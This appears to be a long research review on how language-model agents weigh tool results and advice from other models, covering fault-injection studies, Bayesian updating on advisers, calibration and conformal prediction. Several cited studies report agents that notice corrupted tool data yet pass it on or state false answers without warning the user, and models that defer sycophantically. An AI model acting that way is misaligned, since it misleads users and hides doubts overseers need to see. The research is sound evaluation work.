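With the warning, agents recovered from an average of 81% of temporary faults that came with an error message and about 28% of those that did not, across all nine models. For persistent faults, the figures were 38% and about 18%. The average gap between faults with and without an error message was 37 percentage points.

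The errors were designed to be obvious, so the low scores are striking, but the instructions may have contributed to them. Both prompts told the agent to take every fact from a tool call and never to replace a tool result with its own knowledge. The agent could still make a second call, but these instructions discouraged it from using its own knowledge to question a result. The scores also measure completed tasks, so they include agents that noticed the error but carried on. In one example, an agent recognised that the data were corrupted but still passed them to the next tool.

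### Doubts that do not reach the user

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) separated noticing an error from acting on it. They gave 14 models three kinds of tool. A web search returned pages rewritten to contain a false answer, often one that had once been true, such as the name of a former German chancellor. A language-model subagent returned a document summary in which one main claim was false. A code executor returned numbers multiplied or divided by a random factor, sometimes with the sign reversed.

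They measured how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, then repeated the calculation for items the model had answered correctly without a tool.

| Tool | All items | Items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The second column is more troubling. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered search results. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, took a smaller version of the search test. They repeated the false answer about half the time overall, and in 33% to 40% of the cases where they had known the right answer.

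Some of this trust is reasonable, because a search engine usually has newer information than a model's memory, and searching again in this experiment would have returned the same false answer. Trust in the code executor is harder to defend. Full reasoning was available for two Qwen models. In the runs where they gave the executor's wrong number as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

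Counting from final answers alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how often these Qwen models noticed an error. Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activations, recorded just after the code executor replied. It separated corrupted replies from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. The activations evidently carried information about the error that did not always affect what the models wrote.

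Models may also be more likely to repeat a false number when it comes from a tool than when it comes from the user. In a test of six models, agents repeated 40% of the false numbers that came from the code executor, but only 2% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap.

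Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The catalogue silently mishandled the request, for instance by ignoring one condition, and returned a wrong count. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74% of these runs on average, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89%. Even an explicit warning may not change the answer an agent gives.

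The agents could not have seen the mistake in the reply, which was just a number, but the program that ran the tool calls could find it with extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition and the number that do not must add up to the total, and they usually don't when the catalogue ignores the condition. When the program warned the open models that a count had failed this check, they still gave wrong answers in 70% of runs. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, but they reported the number anyway.

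When Dip and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70% to 18%. The agents had apparently assumed they had to give a number. The effect varied widely, and some models were still wrong in more than half of the runs. A warning alone cut wrong answers from 89% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised them slightly for the closely related GPT-5.6 Luna, and it lowered both models' accuracy on fault-free tasks.

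### When does a warning in the prompt help?

Sun and colleagues' disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 35 percentage points. Kraishan tried something similar on the two Claude models, telling the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The instruction had no measurable effect, with detection of quiet faults going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Kraishan's explanation is that Sun and colleagues' models were asked to judge a single output, whereas the agents had to notice a problem while keeping track of a plan. This is plausible but must be incomplete, because the warning in ToolMaze also applied in the middle of a task and helped most models.

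Sun and colleagues' disclaimer and the ToolMaze prompt both warned explicitly that tools can return bad results, while Kraishan's line only asked for a check. The ToolMaze prompt also described what usable data should look like and instructed the agent to stop and report the failure if no other approach worked. Some of ToolMaze's improvement on persistent faults probably comes from the instruction to stop, since stopping was the correct response in tasks with no alternative tool. That instruction cannot explain the improvement on temporary faults, where the agent had to obtain the right data and finish the task.

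The evidence available to the agent also differed. A model can redo a short calculation or notice that a confirmed booking has no number, but it has nothing against which to check a plausible count from a catalogue. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, 74% of answers were wrong with no warning, 73% with a general caution and 72% with a checklist. Telling the agent that it could decline to answer helped only when it also had evidence of a fault.

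Yang and colleagues' results fall in between. When they told six models to resolve conflicts by making further tool calls, the share of the code executor's false numbers that the agents repeated fell from 40% to 30%, but the share for search fell only from 75% to 70%. Accuracy hardly changed when the tools' replies were correct. Telling agents to compare replies with their own knowledge worked better for the subagent. The share fell from 39% to 29%, but accuracy with honest summaries also fell, from 68% to 64%.

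The results suggest that a warning helps when the agent has some way to recognise the error and clear options for what to do next. This reading is tentative because none of these experiments varied the warning's wording, the visibility of the error and the length of the task separately. It is discouraging when the tool is itself a learned model. A caller often consults an X-ray classifier because it cannot read the image well itself, so it has little to check the answer against.

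### Mistakes nobody planted

Almost all of the errors in these experiments were artificial. The exceptions came from the ALFRED test, where only the object detector was a learned tool, and from Wang and Vemuri's *When the Tool Decides* (2026). Even Yang and colleagues' subagent returned summaries that the researchers had prepared and altered in advance.

Using inserted errors limits what the results can show about learned tools. Experimenters usually choose where to put an error without regard to how hard the case is, whereas a classifier's own mistakes tend to fall on difficult or unusual cases, where the caller is also more likely to be unsure. The classifier's mistakes also come with its usual scores, which may contain some information about the error.

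Wang and Vemuri gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a graph neural network as a tool. A graph neural network makes predictions from the connections between items. This one sorted research papers into 40 subjects using their citations, and the researchers did not tamper with its answers. The language model saw each paper's title and the start of its abstract. It could ask the network for a predicted subject with a confidence score, and separately for an anomaly score. The researchers told it in its instructions that a higher anomaly score meant the network was more likely to be wrong.

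Wang and Vemuri grouped the papers by how many of their neighbours in the citation network shared their subject.

| Neighbours with the same subject | Network's accuracy | Caller's accuracy without tools | Caller gave the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 16% | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 20% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 42% | 99.2% |

The caller followed the network's prediction almost every time, even in the group where the network was wrong on 70% of papers. In 83% of cases it made only one call, getting the prediction without requesting the anomaly score. Among the Qwen models that could use the tool, agreement with the network rose with size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

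Wang and Vemuri describe this as blind deference that hurt accuracy, and calculate that choosing the best available answer for each paper would have raised accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points. That figure overstates what the caller lost by deferring, because they chose the best answers knowing which were correct. Some of the alternatives also came from separate runs with a tool this caller did not have, which showed the subjects of neighbouring papers.

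The caller's own guesses were also much less accurate than the network's in every group, so following the network was better than ignoring it. In a further test, two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers. They were right on 32% and 36%, compared with 49% for the network. Disagreeing more often made them less accurate because they often overruled the network when it was right.

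## How far should another model's answer change the caller's mind?

Wang and Vemuri found that a caller can lose accuracy both by always deferring to a callee and by overruling it too often. The caller can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in response to evidence, to work out how much weight an answer deserves. It treats the answer as evidence about the truth, as a doctor treats a test result, and takes into account what it already believes and how often the callee is right.

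### The update in odds form

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the caller is 75% sure of B. The odds of B are the probability of B divided by the probability of A, or 0.75/0.25 = 3. A callee that is right 70% of the time then gives its answer. By Bayes' rule,

odds of B afterwards = odds of B before × P(callee's answer | B is true) / P(callee's answer | A is true).

If the callee answers A, the first probability is 0.3, the chance that it mistakenly answers A when B is true. The second is 0.7. The new odds are 3 × 0.3/0.7 = 9/7, so belief in B falls to 9/16, or 56%. If the callee answers B, the ratio becomes 0.7/0.3, the odds rise to 7, and belief in B rises to 87.5%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The caller starts at ln 3 = 1.10, and the callee's answer subtracts or adds ln(7/3) = 0.85.

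The caller should answer B in both cases. With two options, a callee that is right 70% of the time cannot overturn a belief of 75%. The call may still be worthwhile, since a caller that is 56% confident has more reason to check or to warn the user than one that is 87.5% confident. But if the only aim is to pick an answer and the call takes any time or money, the caller should skip it. Models do not reliably reason this way. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models consulted an expert even when the scoring rules gave them fewer points for a correct expert answer than for a wrong answer of their own.

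With more than two options, the caller also needs to know which mistakes the callee tends to make. Kawada and Kellis (2026) give the general formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. If the callee has reliability *r*, it answers *v* with probability *r* when *v* is true. When some other answer *y* is true, it answers *v* with probability (1 − *r*) times the share of its mistakes on *y* that are *v*.

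Suppose there are six options. The caller puts 75% on B, 5% on A and 20% on the other four together, and a callee that is right 70% of the time answers A. If the callee's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, it answers A 6% of the time when another option is correct. Belief in A then rises from 5% to 38%, and belief in B falls to 49%. If the callee instead mistakes B for A 20% of the time, belief in A rises to 18% and belief in B stays at about 76%.

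### When both models make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the two models err independently given the truth. In the two-option example, that means the callee is right 70% of the time whether or not the caller is right. This assumption probably fails for two models that read the same blurred image or learned from the same web pages.

The table keeps the caller at 75% and the callee at 70%, and varies only how their mistakes overlap.

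| Callee is right when caller is wrong | Callee is right when caller is right | Belief in B if callee answers A | Belief in B if callee answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 55% | 95% |
| 70% (independent) | 70% | 56% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 0% | 93% | 100% | 74% |

A callee that is right on only 10% of the caller's mistakes provides no information, because it repeats the caller's answer 90% of the time whether that answer is right or wrong. If the callee is right on none of the caller's mistakes, it disagrees only when the caller is right, so disagreement should make the caller certain of its own answer, B.

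The callee's overall accuracy is 70% throughout, so a caller with only this figure cannot work out how far to move toward the callee's answer. It also needs the callee's accuracy on the cases the caller gets wrong, which is hard to guess from a tool's description and differs between callers.

Belief in B never falls below 50% in the table because the caller is right more often than the callee. With two options, a caller that switches at every disagreement always gives the callee's answer, which is right 70% of the time. A caller that never switches is right 75% of the time. Shared mistakes therefore change how sure the caller should be, but not which answer is more likely to be right.

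### Expert reports as evidence

Decision analysts worked on this problem before language models existed. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, Morris (1974) set out a framework in which a decision maker first describes mathematically what he or she knows about an expert, then uses Bayesian inference to combine the expert's opinion with his or her own. The decision maker models the expert's report instead of simply adopting it. Morris also addressed how much an expert is worth in money, which corresponds to a caller's decision about whether to call another model.

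*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995) calls this approach supra-Bayesian and contrasts it with the linear opinion pool, a weighted average of the stated probabilities. The two methods can move the caller's confidence in opposite directions. If the caller gives B 75% and the callee gives it 70%, an equal-weight average is 72.5%, so the callee's agreement would make the caller slightly less confident. If their errors are independent, the Bayesian answer is 87.5%. The average can't exceed the higher of the two probabilities, even though two independent opinions in favour of B are stronger evidence than either alone.

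Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. Their simple rules for responding to other people's probabilities match full Bayesian updating when the likelihoods take a particular simple form. If the callee's 70% rests on the same evidence as the caller's 75%, though, there is little synergy, and the average is closer to the right answer. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, provide a taxonomy and an annotated bibliography of the many earlier proposals for combining probabilities.

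A popular shortcut is to multiply the caller's probabilities by the other model's and rescale the results so they sum to 1. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that a decision maker should combine probabilities this way when consulting one calibrated expert about a continuous quantity. With two options, the same method gives the 56% above, because B gets 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, A gets 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, and 0.225 is about 56% of their sum.

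Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives the wrong answer when both come from the same information. Suppose a caller and a classifier each give a new patient a 5% chance of pneumonia, based only on the 5% rate on the patient's ward. Multiplying and rescaling lowers the chance to 0.3%, although neither model has any evidence specific to this patient, because the calculation counts the ward's low rate twice.

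*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) makes the general form of this objection to a multiplicative rule that Morris had derived from axioms. The rule doesn't let the decision maker express a belief about how the two assessments depend on each other. Morris had hoped to spare decision makers from having to specify a complicated likelihood function, but the paper argues that calibrating the expert properly requires the same work.

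Some callees return a measurement instead of a choice. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (Lindley, 1983) considers several people who each state a mean and a standard deviation for an unknown quantity. The usual method assumes normal distributions and weights each mean by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the caller estimates that a heart is 0.46 times as wide as the chest, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a measuring tool returns 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weighted result is 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.009. This is more precise than either estimate, even though they are so far apart that at least one is probably badly off.

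Lindley recommended *t*-distributions, which allow for large errors more readily. With them, a wide gap between the estimates casts doubt on both and can widen the combined distribution. A *t*-distribution is the more sensible assumption for a learned tool that sometimes fails badly.

The Bayesian approach requires a record of the caller's answer, the callee's answer and the truth for the same cases. A small record can be enough for a rough update. Suppose the caller was 75% sure in each of 100 past cases and wrong in 25 of them, and the callee was right in 10 of those 25. The 95% confidence interval for the callee's accuracy on the caller's mistakes runs from about 23% to 59%. If the callee's overall accuracy is 70%, belief in B after a disagreement should be between 57% and 65%.

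The bigger difficulty is that someone has to establish the truth in each case, and the cases have to resemble the current one. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a system that builds such a record from verified answers. It compares the most reliable adviser's ability with the model's own on the question before deciding whether to use advice.

### Do models move by the right amount?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues compared language models with the Bayesian calculation in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). In their main test, they asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. The model got about three-quarters of such questions right.

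Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model chose between two options, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the scores it assigned to them, rescaled to improve calibration. In the second, the prompt described another language model with a stated accuracy of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%. This adviser either agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. The prompt also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model then gave a final answer. It saw every question once in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

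The researchers invented the adviser and set its answer and accuracy according to the condition, so its advice contained no real information about the cities.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. Both figures average over trials with opposing advice, supporting advice and no advice. When the prompt showed the first answer, Gemma changed it only after opposing advice, in 39.2% of those trials. When the prompt hid the first answer, Gemma changed it in 85.0% of trials with opposing advice and almost never with supporting advice. The 32.5% average implies that Gemma also changed its answer in about 12% of the hidden trials with no advice, just from answering the question again.

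The ideal observer in this experiment uses the odds calculation from the start of this section. The first-turn confidence is the prior, and the adviser's stated accuracy determines the likelihoods. Kumaran and colleagues divided the model's actual change in confidence by the ideal change, so a ratio of 1 means the update was the right size. They could not calculate this ratio for o1-preview because its internal scores are not public.

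| Model | Changed after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, first answer shown | Update ratio, opposing advice | Update ratio, supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | n/a | n/a |

The ratios come from trials with the first answer hidden. With the answer visible, Gemma 3 12B's ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, after a correction for the extra confidence it gained from seeing its own answer. In the worked example, opposing advice should lower belief in B by 19 percentage points, from 75% to 56%. A ratio of 2.58 means a drop 2.58 times as large, which would leave belief in B at about 27% and make the caller switch to the less likely answer.

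Ratios are unstable when the ideal change is small and undefined for a 50% adviser, whose answer should change nothing. The switching points are easier to interpret. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 0.77 for a 50% adviser, 0.92 for a 60% adviser and 0.96 for a 70% adviser. An ideal observer would switch only below 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, respectively. Gemma often abandoned an answer it was 75% sure of because of an adviser that the prompt described as no better than chance.

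Showing the model its own first answer had the opposite effect and raised its confidence in that answer. With no advice, Gemma's confidence was 21 points too high on average when its first answer was visible. After opposing advice, this bias partly offset the model's overreaction to the advice, so its confidence in the first answer was 9 points too high when that answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. GPT-4o's confidence was 25 points too low even when its answer was visible.

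Gemma resisted changing a visible first answer only when it was presented as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different language model, Gemma changed it about as often as when it was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%). Gemma was also not just copying what it saw, because it changed a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time in a test where it had to say which of two numbers was even. A caller that drafts an answer before calling a tool may therefore respond quite differently to the tool's reply than a caller that calls the tool first.

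### Was the ideal observer fair?

The prompt described the adviser to the model as "trained on exactly the same dataset", but the ideal observer treats the adviser's errors as independent of the model's. Two models with the same training data would probably have many of the same gaps in knowledge, so the right benchmark may be closer to the lower rows of the earlier table.

That correction makes the models look worse. Suppose the adviser is right on only 40% of the questions the model gets wrong. Opposing advice should then lower belief in B by 15 points instead of 19, and supporting advice should raise it by 5 points instead of 12.5. If Gemma's average ratios applied to this case, its response to opposing advice would be about 3.2 times too large, and its response to supporting advice, which looked almost ideal before the correction, would be about 2.7 times too large. Kumaran and colleagues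 emphasise that models overweight opposing advice but not supporting advice, but this contrast depends heavily on assuming independence.

Shared difficulty could excuse some of the models' switching at high confidence, because an adviser that averages 70% is probably right more often on questions that the model finds easy. If the adviser is right on 90% of the questions where the model is 95% sure, a disagreement should lower the model's confidence to 68%, compared with 89% for the ideal observer, which uses the adviser's average accuracy.

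Switching to the 50% adviser's answer is hard to justify when the model is 75% confident in its own. The adviser would have to be right on more than 75% of those questions, and would therefore have to do worse than chance on others. With two options, whether the two models share mistakes doesn't affect which answer is the better bet. The line in the prompt allowing the model to change its answer if it wanted to may have read as a hint, since people often say this when an answer is wrong.

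### The label on the source

A caller is rarely told how accurate its callee is, and often knows little more than its name or role. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how such labels affect four models: Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They used 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgement).

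In the first experiment, the researchers added a claim to the prompt that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had given a particular answer. They chose that answer at random, so it was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had endorsed it.

| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine other language models | Wrong answers with no group |
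|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Friends had about the same effect as other language models. The last column gives the range across the four models. This range matters because Bajaj and Tiganj count every wrong answer that matches the group as conformity, even if the model would have given that answer anyway. On BoolQ, nine unanimous language models raised the error rate by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, while nine experts raised it by about 25.

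The researchers also measured how far Llama's log-odds on BoolQ shifted towards a group of nine that opposed the correct answer. The shift was 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for other language models and 2.31 for friends. By the odds formula, nine independent advisers would justify a shift of 7.97 if each were right 71% of the time, and a shift of 3.70 if each were right 60% of the time. These percentages are only rough equivalents, because a model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" are often overconfident.

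In the second experiment, the models received opposite answers from one person and one language model. They seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. When the person was an expert, they changed it in 7% of BoolQ and StrategyQA trials and 13% of ETHICS trials. When the person was a friend, they changed it in 4% and 10%. Changes were towards the expert 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS, but towards the friend 40%, 38% and 28% of the time, so another language model usually influenced the models more than a friend did. Overall, labelling the person an expert multiplied the odds of moving towards that person by 14.45 (95% confidence interval 10.99 to 19.02).

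Following the experts may have been reasonable, since the models had no way to know that the answers were random, and nine unanimous experts would normally be strong evidence. The results are more worrying for a caller that has better information available. A specialist classifier may well be more accurate than a human expert on its own task, and a caller can learn very little about its accuracy from a label such as "language model".

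Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested whether labeling another assistant a specialist makes models more likely to reverse their answers. Models answered yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, with the relevant text in front of them, and were then told that another assistant disagreed. In the most controlled comparison, the other assistant's two-sentence argument was identical whether it was anonymous or "specialized in the domain". The specialist label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reverse their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3).

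Models also responded to statements about reliability, but not in proportion to how informative those statements were. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of its answers when an expert disagreed and 8.8% when the expert had a stated track record. Adding "but they may be wrong", which is true of every expert, cut the rate to 1.4%.

Tang and Lin derive a test for whether changing answers raises accuracy. A model that starts with a share *a* of its answers right must change its wrong answers more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as often as its right ones, which is nine times at 90% accuracy. None of the five models in the main experiment passed this test when a specialist disagreed, and they lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers and lost no accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points.

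But the nine-to-one bar is higher than a caller would usually face. The other assistant in this experiment always disagreed, so it was right only when the model was wrong. A real callee agrees most of the time. If a 90% accurate caller uses an 85% accurate callee with independent errors, they disagree on 22% of two-option questions, and the caller is right on 61% of those. To avoid losing accuracy on those questions, the caller needs to change its wrong answers only about 1.6 times as often as its right ones.

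### How much of its own view the caller keeps

In the odds formula, the caller's prior belief counts in full. Kawada and Kellis measured whether it does in practice, using multi-step arithmetic problems and nine open models. They recorded how likely each model considered various answers before any advice, then showed it one of them as a tool result or a user's remark. From this they estimated a prior weight *w* in

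log-odds afterwards = *w* × log-odds before + effect of the evidence.

A Bayesian caller has *w* = 1, but the nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. Every model had a lower weight for a tool result (0.00 to 0.44) than for a user's remark (0.30 to 0.85). In the running example, a caller with a weight of 0.4 that otherwise treated the callee's answer correctly would be only 40% sure of B after the callee answered A, so it would switch to A when it should have stayed with B.

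The models were especially likely to accept their own typical mistakes. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most common wrong answer to a problem, then tested whether the model accepted it more often than other wrong answers of similar size. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the others 6% of the time. Bayes' rule predicts some difference, because the model already gave that answer a high probability. But this is also the mistake that two models with similar training are most likely to share, so the callee's support for it should count for less.

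The benefit of consulting a callee also varied by problem. Even a wrong answer, if close to the truth, raised the models' accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved alone, but it lowered their accuracy from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved. For a source that is right 80% of the time, with errors close to the truth, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points compared with the best choice for each problem, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

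Making a caller more stubborn is therefore a poor general remedy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models on multiple-choice questions. The models rightly followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. A lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources, and for most models a user's report that the tool had returned the same answer was nearly as persuasive.

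The models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 also rejected useful corrections. Prompts designed to stop models from deferring to users led them to reject useful corrections too. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept answers from experts, textbooks and tools.

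## Can the callee's own confidence be believed?

The odds calculation in the previous section depends on how often the callee is right. The caller can use the callee's average accuracy, but a confidence reported for each answer is more useful because it lets the caller update its estimate more on clear cases than on doubtful ones. The caller can rely on this confidence only if someone has compared it with the truth on cases like those the caller sends. Without that check, it is often too high, usually by more as the inputs become less familiar.

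### What a callee can return

| Callee's output | What the caller can compute |
|---|---|
| A bare label | An update based on how often that label is right on average |
| A score for the label | An update for this case, if the caller knows how often answers with that score are right |
| A probability for every possible answer | The entropy, and how much support the caller's own preferred answer has |
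| A set of possible answers | Which answers to set aside, at a known average error rate |
| Separate predictions from an ensemble | How much the prediction depends on chance differences in training |
| Confidence in words | Nothing numerical, until someone counts how often answers with that wording are right |
| A refusal | A shift in the odds, if refusals are more common when one answer is true |

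A score for the top answer doesn't show how the callee divides the remaining probability. Suppose two callees each give answer A a probability of 55%. The first gives B 43% and a third option 2%, while the second spreads the remaining 45% evenly over nine other answers. The entropies are 1.1 and 2.4 bits, respectively. With the first callee, one more test that separates A from B would nearly settle the question.

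Some methods need the callee's whole output distribution. *Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) calculates the combined uncertainty of a language model and the classifier it calls, and assumes that the classifier's entropy is known.

Even a refusal can be evidence. Suppose an X-ray classifier refuses to classify 10% of images from patients with pneumonia and 5% of images from other patients, perhaps because staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed, where the images come out worse. A refusal then doubles the odds of pneumonia.

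Subagents usually state their confidence in their text. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. A subagent's "90% sure" may therefore need a different correction after a long task than after a short one.

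### Correcting a 95% that means 80%

Suppose a callee reports 95% confidence in an answer, but in past cases its answers at this score were right 80% of the time. The caller had given the same answer a 30% probability. The two possible answers were equally common in the past cases, and the two models' errors are independent given the correct answer.

The caller's starting odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. If the caller takes the callee's 95% at face value, it multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which gives odds of 8.1 and a belief of 89%. The past cases justify multiplying by only 0.80/0.20 = 4, which gives odds of 1.7 and a belief of 63%.

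The caller should adopt the callee's answer in both cases, though at 63% it has much more reason to check. If it had started at 15%, the correction would have changed its choice, because the uncorrected score raises 15% to 77% and the corrected score raises it to only 41%.

When the two answers are not equally common in the past cases, the multiplier changes. If a share *q* of the answers at this score were right, and the answer was true in a share *π* of all the past cases, the multiplier is

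[*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*π* / (1 − *π*)].

Suppose the answer is "pneumonia" and only 20% of the past patients had it. The score then raised the odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, so the caller should raise its own probability from 30% to 87%. If the caller multiplied its odds by 4 instead, it would count the rarity of pneumonia twice.

The estimate also depends on how many past cases there are. If the 80% comes from 100 answers at that score, its 95% confidence interval is 71% to 87%, and the caller's belief in the balanced example could reasonably be from 51% to 74%. With 500 answers, the range for the caller's belief narrows to between 58% and 68%.

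### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that large image and text classifiers were often overconfident and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, removed most of the miscalibration. A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T* before this step. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The developers choose the *T* that gives the true answers the highest likelihood on a set of labelled cases kept out of training, then use it for every new case.

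With two possible answers, a probability of 95% corresponds to a gap of 2.94 between the logits. Dividing by a temperature *T* of 2.12 reduces the gap to 1.39, which corresponds to 80%. The same temperature turns 99% into 90% and 70% into 60%. If the callee was overconfident at 95% but accurate at 70%, any single temperature that corrects the 95% will make the 70% too low.

Temperature scaling never changes which answer the model ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. For one network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling with 5,000 labelled images cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. On a set of Reuters news articles, the error rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. The method offers no formal guarantee, and Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same distribution.

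A caller needs the callee's full set of probabilities to apply a temperature when there are more than two possible answers. If it receives only the top score, it can use histogram binning, which groups past answers by score and replaces each score with the share of answers in its group that were right. The correction from 95% to 80% above is an example. On the same 100-category network, binning reduced the calibration error to 2.7%.

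### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble gets its uncertainty from disagreement between copies of the same model. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes training about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The training objective is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The callee then returns the average of the networks' probabilities.

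For a measurement, each network predicts a mean and a variance. Suppose five networks estimate the width of a heart relative to the chest as 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The combined estimate is 0.50. Its variance is the average of the networks' own variances (0.0004) plus the variance of their means (0.0008), so its standard deviation is 0.035, compared with 0.02 for any single network.

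The method needs no labelled data beyond the training set, but it takes about five times as much compute to train and run, and only someone who can train the callee can use it. It also doesn't guarantee good calibration. Five networks trained on the same Stanford X-rays could all learn the misleading cue that Zhang, Lam and colleagues suspected in the upper right lung, and would then produce the same false positives.

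### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. It works with any trained model and needs a moderate number of new labelled cases, such as 500.

For each labelled case, the user computes 1 minus the probability the callee assigned to the true answer, so a high score means the callee did badly. The user sorts the 500 scores and takes the 451st smallest, because 0.9 × 501 rounds up to 451. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. For example, if the callee gives bacterial pneumonia 0.55, viral pneumonia 0.30 and no pneumonia 0.15, the set contains both kinds of pneumonia.

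If the new case comes from the same source as the other 500, its result is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds however bad the callee is, but a bad callee produces large sets that rule out little.

The 90% is an average over all cases, so the rate can be much lower on hard ones, just as a tool's accuracy can be lower on hard cases than it is overall. If the caller sends only hard cases, the sets may leave out the correct answer far more than 10% of the time.

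The caller's choice of cases can break the assumption behind the guarantee, which is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. A random sample of the caller's real requests can satisfy this condition, but a sample of all the hospital's X-rays does not if the caller sends only the difficult ones.

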